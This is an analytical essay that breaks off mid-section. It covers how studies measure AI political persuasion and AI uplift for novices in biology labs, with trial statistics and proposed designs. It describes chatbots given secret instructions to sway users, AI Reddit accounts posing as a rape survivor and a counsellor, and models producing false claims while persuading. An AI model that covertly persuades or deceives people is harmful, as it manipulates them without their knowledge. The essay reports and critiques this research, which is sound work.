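| Who pays, in money or access? | Several funders who want different answers | One interested funder, or a company that can cut off access |
| Could an unwelcome study disappear? | A public register lists every study at the start | A company can withdraw without anyone hearing of it |
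| Who may reanalyse the results? | Any qualified researcher, including critics | Only people the company approves |

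## Testing whether AI changes political opinions

Each side of the argument over AI persuasion can cite a result from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's November 2026 paper, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They estimated that a single conversation with an openly argumentative chatbot moved support for a policy by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks with a chatbot that slipped similar arguments into everyday conversations moved it by about one point.

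The large figure comes from a survey experiment, in which paid participants receive the treatment and answer questions in a questionnaire. The small one comes from a field experiment, in which people encounter the treatment during their ordinary activities. Both figures can be right because they measure different things.

### How the design changes what a result means

A political chatbot's effect on an electorate depends on how many people talk to it about politics and how much each conversation changes their opinions. If a conversation raises support for a candidate by ten points and 2% of voters have one, support rises by 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points overall. In a survey experiment, researchers pay everyone in the treatment group to have the conversation, so they can measure the ten-point effect but not the share of voters who would have such a conversation on their own.

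Other choices matter too:

| Choice | What one option measures | What the other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Overt or hidden | How far people move when they can see the chatbot taking a side | What a company could do without telling its users |
| One conversation or many weeks | The effect of a concentrated dose | The effect of whatever exposure ordinary use produces |
| Attitudes or behaviour | What people say they think | What they do about it |
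| Control group with no message, or with a human persuader | The total effect of the AI | What the AI adds to existing campaigns |
| Follow-up after minutes or weeks | The immediate shift | What remains by election day |
| Paid participants or ordinary users | The effect of a conversation | Also whether people would choose to have it |

Telling participants that a chatbot may try to persuade them can change the result, even in a survey. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk to a chatbot instructed to change their views. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that AI models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in attitudes by about 48%. Adding which way the chatbot would argue made no significant further difference.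 A study that warns participants about persuasion may therefore measure about half the effect of one that doesn't.

### The survey experiments of December 2025

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, is the largest study of AI persuasion. It reports three preregistered experiments with 76,977 British adults, run partly by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 issues, and rated the statements again. They could stop after two exchanges without losing pay, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

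Participants who had a persuasive conversation with a chatbot ended up an average of 9.4 points closer to its position than people who had no such conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would raise this to 15.9 points, and to 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. These are points on a scale of agreement, not percentages of people who changed sides, and someone who moves from 30 to 39 still disagrees.

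A month after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, participants still showed between 36% and 42% of the immediate shift in their opinions. Chatting with a model was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

The models persuaded people mostly with facts, or claims that sounded like facts. Models told to offer evidence moved people's opinions 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. But the models' claims became less accurate as they offered more evidence. When one version of GPT-4o was told to offer evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims were probably a by-product rather than a source of persuasion, because telling a model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive.

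*Nature* published a companion study of real elections by Hause Lin and colleagues. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025) in the same journal, describes the experiments. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two to three points out of 100, and about a third of that increase remained a month later. The effect was larger than that of a typical political advertisement. It reached double digits in a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, about which voters presumably had weaker opinions.

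Chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates also made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. Conservatives have an obvious reason to doubt this finding, and Lin's team sensibly had both an AI model and a politically balanced group of people check the facts.

### What the reviewers objected to

*Nature* also published the reviewers' reports on *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, so readers can see which doubts the team answered. One anonymous reviewer objected that people who agree to chat with an AI in a survey may be unusually open to its arguments, and that the team had not measured turnout or donations. The same reviewer counted more than 40 statistical models of different outcomes without a correction for multiple testing, and repeated the complaint when the first revision didn't fix it. By the third round, this reviewer had no concerns left, although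 the team couldn't add a measure of turnout because the election was over.

In their signed review, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu pointed out that the chatbots had been told to be respectful and fact-based, so the finding that they persuade through polite, factual argument might only show that they followed instructions. The reviewers also disliked the single scale running from Harris to Trump, because a person in the middle might like both candidates or neither. It was too late to change the scale, and they called this "an excellent argument in favor of registered reports". Nai and Vargiu also wrote the *Nature* commentary, so its favourable verdict is not independent of their review.

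Lin's team responded with new experiments during national elections in Canada and Poland, where the effects were several times larger than in the United States. Chatbots that had to argue without facts persuaded people significantly less. In Poland, removing most of the personalisation made no significant difference. Another reviewer noticed that the paper's main explanation had changed from personalisation to facts. The basic finding, that the conversations shift stated preferences, went through review almost unchanged, so it deserves more confidence than the explanation of why they do.

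### Comparing AI with human persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) found that AI and people were about equally persuasive. It pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, and the average difference between the two was 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. This doesn't contradict the results above, because the comparison group in every study received human persuasion, so an effect near zero doesn't mean that AI failed to persuade.

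The studies behind the average also differ greatly, and they used models ranging from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. Only one of the 12 estimates measured behaviour, specifically how people answered a quiz. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and newer models have since become more persuasive than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI models with champion debaters and professional political canvassers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that the models moved people's views about five points further than these experts did, and also got people to give more money to charity.

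### Opinions and actions

Political campaigns need people to act, and studies of opinion may be a poor guide to whether they will. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether British adults would sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the welfare of pigs. To sign, participants had to leave the questionnaire for a separate page, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic.

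In an experiment with 8,000 people, persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points. In another with 9,950 people and different persuasion strategies, they raised it by 19.7 points. Signatures are much better evidence of political action than ratings from 0 to 100, although signing takes little effort and the researchers were paying participants for their time.

The chatbot versions that most increased support for a petition weren't the ones that most increased signing. In the earlier experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions. In the later one, it was 0.18 across eight strategies. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

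These correlations are very imprecise because they rest on so few points. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5 for 15 conditions, and from −0.6 to 0.8 for eight. The second interval includes a strong correlation, so "uncorrelated" claims too much. The detailed results are better evidence that changing opinions differs from getting signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures (16.2 points). Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Converting opponents and mobilising supporters seem to be different tasks, so a study that measures only one can't substitute for a study of the other.

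Conversations with AI don't always change behaviour. In Cheung (2026), *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants decided how much to donate after talking to an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody. They rated the AI as more trustworthy and convincing than the human, but donations didn't differ between the groups.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

All these studies put people in a conversation they might never have had. Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot service to find out what happens when people choose what to talk about. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Participants used the service for four weeks so that they would get to know it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups on 4 August 2026:

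- A stealth group of 1,422 people used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone.
- A control group of 1,106 used the same chatbot without the instructions.
- A single-conversation group of 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

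The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs and money. They secretly instructed the chatbot to raise it at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fit. Every participant earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

The chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income, and after five weeks only a third of the stealth group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, and by the end the share had reached 60%. Basic income came up in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations.

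| Treatment | Shift towards the chatbot's side, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval | Shift in support for $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth | 0.034 | 0.000 to 0.069 | 1 percentage point |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 | 0.305 to 0.412 | 21 percentage points |

The stealth effect barely counts as significant, and does so because the team had registered a one-sided test (p = 0.025). The one-percentage-point estimate is also imprecise, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7.

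The tenfold gap exists partly because the chatbot argued its assigned side less often in the stealth group. Being in that group raised the chance of having at least one conversation in which it did so by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only people who had such a conversation, the effect on them was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, which is still only a fifth of the overt effect. One likely reason for the remaining gap is that the chatbot wrote less about basic income in stealth conversations. The passages naming it totaled a median of 54 words per stealth conversation and 212 per overt one.

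Timing probably explains some of the rest. The researchers measured the overt effect minutes after the conversation, while many people in the stealth group had last seen an argument weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the survey, the stealth effect was 0.099. If the overt effect faded to 40% of its initial size within a month, roughly as GPT-4o's did in the British experiments, it would fall to about 0.14, and the gap would be fourfold rather than tenfold. Velez and colleagues had registered a second survey four weeks later that would have tested this, but they cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small. They disclosed the cancellation along with five other departures from their plan, and it matters most because nobody knows how much of the 21-point shift survived.

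Both of the models behind the service moved opinions on basic income by more than half a standard deviation in one conversation in a separate paid test, so a weak chatbot isn't a good explanation for the result. Secrecy by itself doesn't seem to prevent persuasion either. Earlier in the summer, the team had paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions to defend social media to half of them and to be balanced with the rest. The group that heard the defence moved 0.17 standard deviations in favour of social media, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. That pilot wasn't preregistered, but it suggests that hidden persuasion works moderately well once people are discussing the subject.

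### Which claims the field experiment undercuts

The experiment badly weakens the argument that survey results show what chatbots do to public opinion in daily life. It also counts against the fear that an AI company could quietly add a line to its chatbot's instructions and change its users' minds about an issue. Even with the cautious approach used in the stealth group, users were slightly more likely to say the service was biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

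Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded the work. The foundation funds a lot of research on the dangers of AI, so a cynic would have expected the opposite result.

The experiment replicated the finding that AI conversations persuade the people who have them. Velez and colleagues didn't test what would happen if a company trained a model specifically to persuade, made it push harder, slanted what it cites, or had it favour one party across hundreds of topics instead of one. They list several of these possibilities and note that effects as small as theirs could matter in a close election. They also give reasons to expect even smaller effects in ordinary use, including the payments, the added features and the choice of an issue on which people are easy to persuade. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasion. They leaned Democratic, and only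 16% were registered Republicans, compared with 31% of voters in the three states.

The evidence favors skeptics who had argued that attention is scarce. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepted the survey results but thought that getting people's attention would be the hard part. He cited an estimate that AI would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign but not transformative.

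Tadepalli argues further that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuaders, there should be signs of them. The absence of such signs is reasonable evidence against enormous effects but weak evidence against small ones, because nobody would notice a half-point shift in an election without a randomised comparison.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

A realistic field experiment can still be worthless as evidence. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind, which provides a built-in measure of persuasion.

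The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without revealing that an AI had written them. Some accounts posed as invented people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some replies, another model first guessed the poster's age, gender and politics from earlier posts. Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, but the researchers falsely told the AI that users had consented.

The researchers told the forum's moderators only after they had finished, and the moderators told the forum's users in April 2025. A draft paper reported that the AI comments won deltas several times as often as human ones. Users were furious, Reddit threatened legal action, and the university formally warned the lead researcher. The team then decided not to publish.

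On paper, the design improved on the survey experiments by using unpaid people, a real forum and an outcome that the researchers hadn't invented. But without a published article or open data, readers can't properly cite the result or check it. Checking would have mattered because people visit that forum prepared to change their minds, and a made-up story of abuse may persuade them for reasons unrelated to AI. The deception also gave anyone who disliked the finding a good reason to distrust the researchers.

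Velez and colleagues showed that hidden persuasion doesn't require this. Their participants agreed to a study in which they might encounter persuasive information, but weren't told the topic or that the chatbot would argue for one side. Knowing that they might encounter persuasion may have made them a little warier. Orchinik and Rand's warning halved persuasion, but it was more explicit and came immediately before the conversation. It is reasonable to accept a somewhat weaker effect to get a result that people can use.

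### A design that both sides could sign

Suppose a believer thinks chatbots can already sway elections, and a skeptic thinks the effects measured in surveys disappear outside them. They could test overt persuasion on a real ballot measure, using the official vote count as the main outcome. Individual votes are secret, but many American states publish results for each precinct, the small area served by one polling place.

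The team picks 700 precincts and randomly assigns half to a chatbot that argues for the measure and half to one that argues against it. Voters in every precinct get the same invitation to discuss the measure with an AI that will argue one side, with no reward for accepting. People who follow the link learn that it is a study and decide whether to continue. Because the invitations are identical, a difference in the vote between the two groups beyond chance would have to come from the conversations, or from what people told their neighbours about them.

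The believer designs the chatbot and the invitations, so they can't later object that the attempt at persuasion was too weak. Their budget per voter is limited to what a real campaign might spend. The skeptic chooses the ballot measure from a list that both accept. A neutral arbiter holds the data, and the team fixes the remaining details in advance, much like in the sample pre-analysis plan for a chatbot experiment.

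They agree that a gap of one percentage point between the two sets of precincts would matter. A campaign that used the chatbot unopposed would then gain half a point of the vote, or one point on the margin. If precinct results vary with a standard deviation of four points after adjusting for past elections, the standard error of the gap is

4 × √(2/350) ≈ 0.30 points.

The study would have about a 90% chance of detecting a one-point gap. If there were no effect, the confidence interval would extend about 0.6 points on either side of zero. A one-point gap would require 5% of voters to talk to the chatbot and each conversation to raise the chance of voting its way by ten percentage points.

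The team couldn't tell from a null result alone whether people had ignored the invitation or been unmoved by the arguments. So it also pays people in other precincts to have the same conversations a month before the election, and asks them after the election how they voted. With 2,500 answers for each side, and a standard deviation of 35 points after adjusting for earlier intentions, the interval would extend about two points either way. The team sets the threshold for this test at a four-point gap.

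Before the study begins, both sign this table:

| Official vote in the precincts | Reported votes of paid participants | What each must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of at least one point, with an interval above zero | Any result | The skeptic accepts that a campaign can move real votes with a chatbot |
| Whole interval below one point | Gap of at least four points, with an interval above zero | The skeptic accepts that conversations can change votes a month later, and the believer accepts that too few people have them to matter at this budget |
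| Whole interval below one point | Whole interval below four points | The believer accepts that shifts in survey answers don't carry over to votes on this measure |
| Anything else | Any other result | Both call the study inconclusive |

Giving each side of the measure the same number of precincts should keep the experiment from favouring either, but it could still tip a very close vote by chance, so the team should avoid any measure where polls show the two sides within a couple of points of each other. The team would also need approval from an ethics board and advice on election law.

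## Testing whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology

As with persuasion, the measured effect of AI on novices in biology depends heavily on the setting. AI helps novices a lot with problems they solve at a computer, but it made no clear difference in the one large laboratory trial.

### What an uplift study compares

In an uplift study, researchers give two similar groups the same tasks, let only one group use AI, and compare the results. The group without AI can usually search the internet, as a real novice could. So far, researchers have assessed test scores, written plans and laboratory work.

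Tests are easy to run and mark, but a novice can copy a model's answer without understanding it, so the score partly measures the model's ability. Written plans are closer to the real danger, but nobody carries them out, and graders can miss a small mistake that would ruin the work. Laboratory work is the most realistic measure but the hardest to study, and someone who gets nine steps out of ten right still fails.

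In the simplest case, the chance of success is the chance of choosing a workable approach multiplied by the chance of carrying it out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises the chance of choosing a workable approach from 20% to 80%, but the chance of carrying it out stays at 10%. Overall success then rises from 2% to 8%. A campaigner can say that AI quadrupled the success rate, and a developer can say that 92% of people with AI still failed.

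### The early studies

Two studies from 2024 evaluated written plans. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, a research institute, compared attack plans written by 36 people with varied expertise, some using a chatbot and others only the internet. The chatbot made no statistically significant difference. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. AI raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

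*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, concludes that the early controlled studies found limited evidence that chatbots added much to what people could already do with the internet. This conclusion is fair, but the studies were small and tested models that are long out of date. Some of RAND's participants also struggled with chatbots refusing to answer, so the result partly reflects the safeguards of the time.

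Neither study involved any laboratory work. Romero-Severson and colleagues tried that in 2025 with ten people, which was too few to settle anything.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the first large laboratory trial from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety filters, so the trial tested what they could do rather than what the companies would normally allow. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

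Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks: pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. The team told them the goals but not how to reach them. The main outcome was whether a person completed cell culture, cloning and virus production, which together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were low-risk, and the virus was harmless and couldn't copy itself.

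The team can rebut most accusations that it steered the results because of how it designed the study. It registered the main outcome before participants started and the full analysis plan before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which group. An independent statistician assigned participants to groups using a public source of random numbers, so outsiders can check that nobody rigged the assignments. Participants handed in samples under code names, and two couriers mixed the groups' samples together before the assessors saw them.

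After the sessions ended, the team lowered the threshold for success in virus production, because the supplies it had provided made the original one too demanding. It also replaced its planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. It made both changes before it knew which results came from which group, so it couldn't have chosen them to favor one side.

The study was funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies; Sentinel Bio, which funds work against biological threats; and the Packard Foundation. The first two have different reasons to care about the result, and each had a representative on the advisory board that assessed the risks of publishing and approved publication. Neither had authority over the design, but a suspicious reader might still object to funders sitting on that board.

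| Share of each group that succeeded | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row represents five people without AI and four with it (p = 0.759). Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, and Active Site acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could have changed this result.

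### What the trial could and could not detect

The team had expected many more people to finish the core tasks, with 18.8% succeeding in the internet group and 40.4% in the AI group. A trial of this size would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. When success is as rare as 6.6%, a trial of the same size can reliably detect only a much larger relative effect.

Suppose AI had really raised success from 6.6% to 20%. The standard error of the difference between two groups of about 76 would be

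√((0.066 × 0.934 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 76) ≈ 0.054, or 5.4 percentage points.

The team used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI. Such a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 2.49 standard errors, which in this trial was 13.4 percentage points. That is a rise from 6.6% to 20%, so the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect was about a tripling.

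The internet group had five successes, so the AI group would have needed 13 for a statistically significant result. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would mean about 12% of the AI group succeeding. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would mean about 17% succeeding.

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62. That rules out the increase to 40% that the team had planned for, but not a doubling, which could matter a great deal to someone trying to prevent an epidemic. A developer who cites the trial as proof that AI doesn't help novices in the laboratory is claiming more than the result supports.

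With the same number of people, the trial could detect smaller effects on easier tasks. Since 55% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, it could reliably have detected a rise to about 74%. The actual figure was 69%. The benefit among people who attended nearly every session was statistically significant only because the test was one-sided. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.05. The team also tested cell culture and three other tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests.

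### Signs of faster progress

Because so few people finished, the team also combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts from loose assumptions and updates them with the data. The team estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The interval for the main outcome has the same upper limit by coincidence, but it describes a different quantity.

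This estimate is more precise than the main result because the model assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related. Someone who thinks that AI helps with cell culture but not with cloning has little reason to accept that assumption. The team also chose the model after seeing the data. The estimate is a sensible best guess, but it shouldn't convince a skeptic the way the registered test could have.

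Other results suggest that AI helped people get further. The AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and in fewer attempts. When Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so an early lead in a task tends to show up at every later step. In a statistical model of how far people got in each task, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

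AI probably helped novices get started and make progress. It is much less clear that AI would have helped them finish if they had had more time, because the only step where the AI group fell behind was the last step of cloning.

### Larger gains at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities ran the computer-based study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave novices eight sets of hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest, and reported that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

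Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The larger figure, 4.16, appears to be an odds ratio, and the paper labels its interval that way. Odds compare the chance of being right with the chance of being wrong, and an odds ratio above one is always larger than the plain ratio of the two rates. Readers who take 4.16 to mean "four times as many right answers" will therefore overestimate the effect.

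Scale AI promotes the study by saying that AI can sometimes make up for years of studying biology within hours. *Novice Uplift?*, a newsletter post drafted with AI's help, objects that people who get 17% of answers right are still not competent. It adds that only one task was clearly dual-use (useful for both peaceful and harmful ends), and that AI showed no benefit there. On that task, people averaged 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without it.

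The questions were very hard, which weakens the objection about low scores. On a virology test, experts scored 22%, novices with AI 28% and novices without it 5%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had up to 90, so the study's claim that AI put novices ahead of experts on some tests needs a large qualification.

The dual-use task is weak evidence for either side. Zhang and colleagues gave participants a published article that contained much of what they needed, which left AI less to add, and accidentally omitted part of the instructions. In the other tests, ten people without a scientific background supplied all the novices' answers for six of the eight problem sets. They alternated between working with and without AI, so the comparison is fair for those ten, but ten people are too few to represent novices in general.

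On most of the tests, the best model working alone also beat the novices who had access to models. A novice could do well by passing along a model's answers, and novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. That strategy is less useful in a laboratory, where someone has to notice when the advice isn't working.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what any AI safety evaluation measured and which claims the measurement supports. The computer-based study supports the claim that AI lets novices answer hard biology questions they would otherwise get wrong, but not claims about what they could make. The laboratory trial doesn't support claims about later models.

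### Unskilled hands or bad advice

The obvious way to reconcile the studies is to say that AI helps with thinking but not with handling cells and liquids. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for physical work. Some readers of the trial went further and took it as confirmation that tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire only by practice, is the real barrier. Others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough.

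This dispute matters for policy. If novices are held back by a lack of hands-on skill, better chatbots will change little and the null result should hold for years, but if bad advice held them back, the result may already be out of date.

Neither explanation fully fits the trial's data. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense if novices needed to watch someone do the work. But AI seemed to help with cell culture, which depends heavily on physical skill, and didn't help with finishing cloning, which involves a lot of computer analysis. Hong and colleagues also reported that the models often gave wrong answers about the DNA and materials for cloning, and that people who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

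In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans worked with Jon Sanders to test these explanations on one part of the cloning task. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, was a joint project of SecureBio and RAND. Before starting the physical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of those 56 went on to succeed, so the physical work looked like the main obstacle.

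But many of those 56 people had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues read the participants' laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people had used a wrong combination, including the four whom the original analysis had already counted as wrong. Another four had used the right pieces with an unsuitable method. That left 29 people who reached the hands-on stage with a choice that could have worked.

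The last row of the table is an estimate of how many people would have succeeded if everyone in the AI group had made a workable choice and then done as well as the people who actually made one.

| AI group, molecular cloning | Original coding | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 77 | 77 |
| Reached the hands-on stage with a workable choice | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable choice | 21% | 41% |
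| Expected successes if everyone had chosen well | 16 or 17 | 32 |

Perfect advice about this choice would have added four or five successes under the original coding, but could have added as many as 20 under the new one. A single change in how researchers interpret the notebooks therefore makes the choice look like a major obstacle instead of a minor one.

The 32 figure is an upper limit. People who chose well were probably more able or more careful than the rest, so the others might have failed at the bench even with the right materials. Rodriguez and colleagues make the same point about their 41%. Of the 29 people who made a workable choice, 17 still failed, so hands-on skill, or something else about the physical work, remained a serious obstacle.

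They also picked this part of the task because they expected AI to be useful there and because the outcome was easy to check. Those are good practical reasons, but a step chosen this way can't show how much bad advice mattered in the other tasks. The recoded figures cover only the AI group, so they don't show whether the internet group chose any better.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle badly written questions better. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift. That is plausible, but good advice helps only if a novice asks for it, believes it and follows it, which only a trial with people can test.

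### Why the reanalysis was possible, and who did it

The Active Site team kept notebooks, records of material requests and full transcripts of the conversations with AI, and let others study them. Without the notebooks, people would still be arguing about whether tacit knowledge explains the drop from 56 people to 12. The final success rates alone can't settle that, because a novice can fail from either bad advice or poor lab technique.

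The reanalysts had an interest in the outcome, though. SecureBio works on biological threats, so its case for action is stronger if AI is becoming more helpful to novices. The reanalysis links to a post SecureBio had already published rejecting the idea of a tacit knowledge barrier, and several SecureBio staff had worked on the computer-based study that found large gains. Two of the four reanalysts also appear in the original paper's acknowledgements, Sanders for help with the trial and Nelly Mak for comments on the manuscript.

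The recoding is still defensible, because its rule is clear and counting what people used measures their choices better than counting what they asked for. But reading notebooks requires judgment, and a skeptic may reasonably question the borderline cases. The remedy is to have someone who believes in the tacit knowledge barrier code the same notebooks separately, without knowing who succeeded, and publish both sets of counts. This small many-analyst study would cost far less than a new trial.

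### Trials that outlast the models

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant, according to an essay by one of its senior authors that METR published. The author argues that money isn't the main constraint, because a leading set of biology test questions can cost as much, with two such sets estimated at $0.4 million and $2.9 million. People who can run a trial like this are harder to find, since this one needed four of them for more than a year. The essay also advertises jobs at Active Site, so it isn't a neutral source on whether more of these trials are needed.

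Time is a bigger problem. Four new frontier models came out during the eight-week trial. The AI group got GPT-5 in August, partway through, and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then newer models had replaced the ones most participants had used. A company that decides within weeks whether to release a model can't wait that long for evidence.

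METR proposes running large trials about every six months to check the cheaper tests that companies can run on every model. If the tests show steep improvement and the trials don't, people should trust the tests less. METR acknowledges that this works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release. A developer who publishes a model's files for anyone to download can't take them back. This limit is awkward because the people who want to publish models freely benefit most from a finding of no uplift.

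Some of a trial's findings remain useful after the models it tested are outdated. Experts had disagreed about how many novices could do this work without AI, and the trial provides a first estimate of 6.6%. Future teams can use that figure to decide how many participants they need, but they will still need their own comparison group because their participants, laboratory and internet tools will differ.

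No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models seems to have reported results by early December 2026. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduced 100 routine problems in interpreting laboratory data, but AI agents work on them alone, so it doesn't measure how much AI helps people. Anthropic reported a test with people in its 2026 safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 when they wrote plans with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, although the graders found no plan fully workable. This gain is larger than the one OpenAI found in 2024, but it comes from experts working on paper. Experts may be the first people AI makes dangerous, but few studies have measured how much it helps them in a laboratory.

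### What researchers can't publish

Researchers in this area can't answer skeptics by posting their data as easily as researchers in most fields can, because a record of which questions got useful answers from an AI model could help someone who wants to cause harm. Hong and colleagues made their registration, analysis plan and code public, but the public materials they list don't include the notebooks or the transcripts. Zhang and colleagues used several private sets of questions and left out operational details, so outsiders also can't fully check a critic's claim that most of Zhang and colleagues' tasks were harmless.

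The laboratory team reduced the problem by using harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, which makes more of the record safe to share. But anyone who dislikes the result can now object that the stand-in was easier or harder than the real thing. The trial also provided the laboratory and supplies, which a real novice would have to find, and this makes its success rates too high as a guide to real danger. The eight-week limit biases the rates in the other direction, because a determined novice would keep going.

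A team can still publish counts for every step, the rules for coding them and a list of what it has withheld. It can also let a few critics from each camp read the withheld material under supervision. So far, the people known to have reanalysed the transcripts come from organisations that study biological threats. Someone who suspects that the danger is exaggerated will want the transcripts read by a person who shares that suspicion.

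### A trial that could separate the explanations

Repeating the trial with newer models would show whether uplift has grown, but if it showed no uplift, people would again argue about whether participants were limited by their lab skills or by the models' advice. Adding a third group would help settle this. The team would treat this group like the internet group, except that they would give it the correct answer when participants choose their DNA for cloning.

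The two readings of the first trial predict different cloning success rates for the third group. If the original coding is right, about 21% should succeed, hardly more than the 18% who succeeded with the internet alone. If the recoding is right, as many as 41% could. With 76 people in the group, the standard error would be about five points, small enough to tell 21% from 41%. A result near 30% would mean both readings are partly true.

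Believers in tacit knowledge and their critics could record conditional forecasts for each possible result. If the third group did much better than the internet group, the AI group's result would show whether current models help novices as much as the correct answer does. If the third group did no better than the internet group, believers in tacit knowledge would have much stronger evidence than they have now.

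## Measuring whether AI models are politically biased

The two sides of the debate over political bias in AI models disagree about what an unbiased answer would look like, whereas people who argue about AI and biology at least agree on what it means to grow human cells. Even if a study records a model's answers perfectly, a skeptic can still say that the researchers chose the wrong neutral point.

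### Rival standards of neutrality

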